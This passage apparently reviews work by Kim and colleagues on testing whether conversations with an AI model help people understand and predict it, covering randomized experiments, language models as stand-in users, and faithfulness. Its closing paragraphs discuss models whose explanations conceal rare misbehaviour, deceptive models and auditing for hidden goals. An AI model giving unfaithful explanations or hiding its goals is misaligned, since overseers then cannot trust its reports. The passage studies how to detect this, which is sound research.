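Another test is whether the user can improve the model after talking to it. For example, she might learn that the model understands a program poorly and needs the program's documentation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this test may measure only the improvement in the model, which researchers could perhaps achieve more easily without explanations.

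They also acknowledge that the user's replies are part of the method, a situation they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Users differ in what they know and how they prefer to learn, and a small change in wording can change the model's answer. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) also argues that explanations that depend on the course of a conversation are hard to reproduce or compare.

This is a smaller problem if we only want to know the average effect. An experimenter could randomly assign people either to talk to the model or to read a fixed explanation for the same length of time, then have both groups predict the model's behaviour in the same new cases without help. Even if every conversation were different, the experiment would show whether talking helped these people more than reading did, though not which part of the conversation made the difference.

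Such experiments are expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users during development. They regard this as a quick, cheap signal but still consider results in real tasks critical. Their caution makes sense because GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave very different results when Hong and Roth used them to predict another model's answers.

Faithfulness is a harder problem because a model may be unable to report why it behaves as it does. It might handle long texts badly, for instance, and fail to mention this. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* adds that fluent reasons need not reflect the computation that produced an answer. Testing users' predictions can reveal a false explanation that misleads them, but only for the kinds of cases in the test. A model's explanations could teach people to predict its ordinary behaviour very well without revealing that it misbehaves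 in rare circumstances.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its internal workings, then check whether its explanations match the changes. They accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. For high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect its internals may be more suitable.
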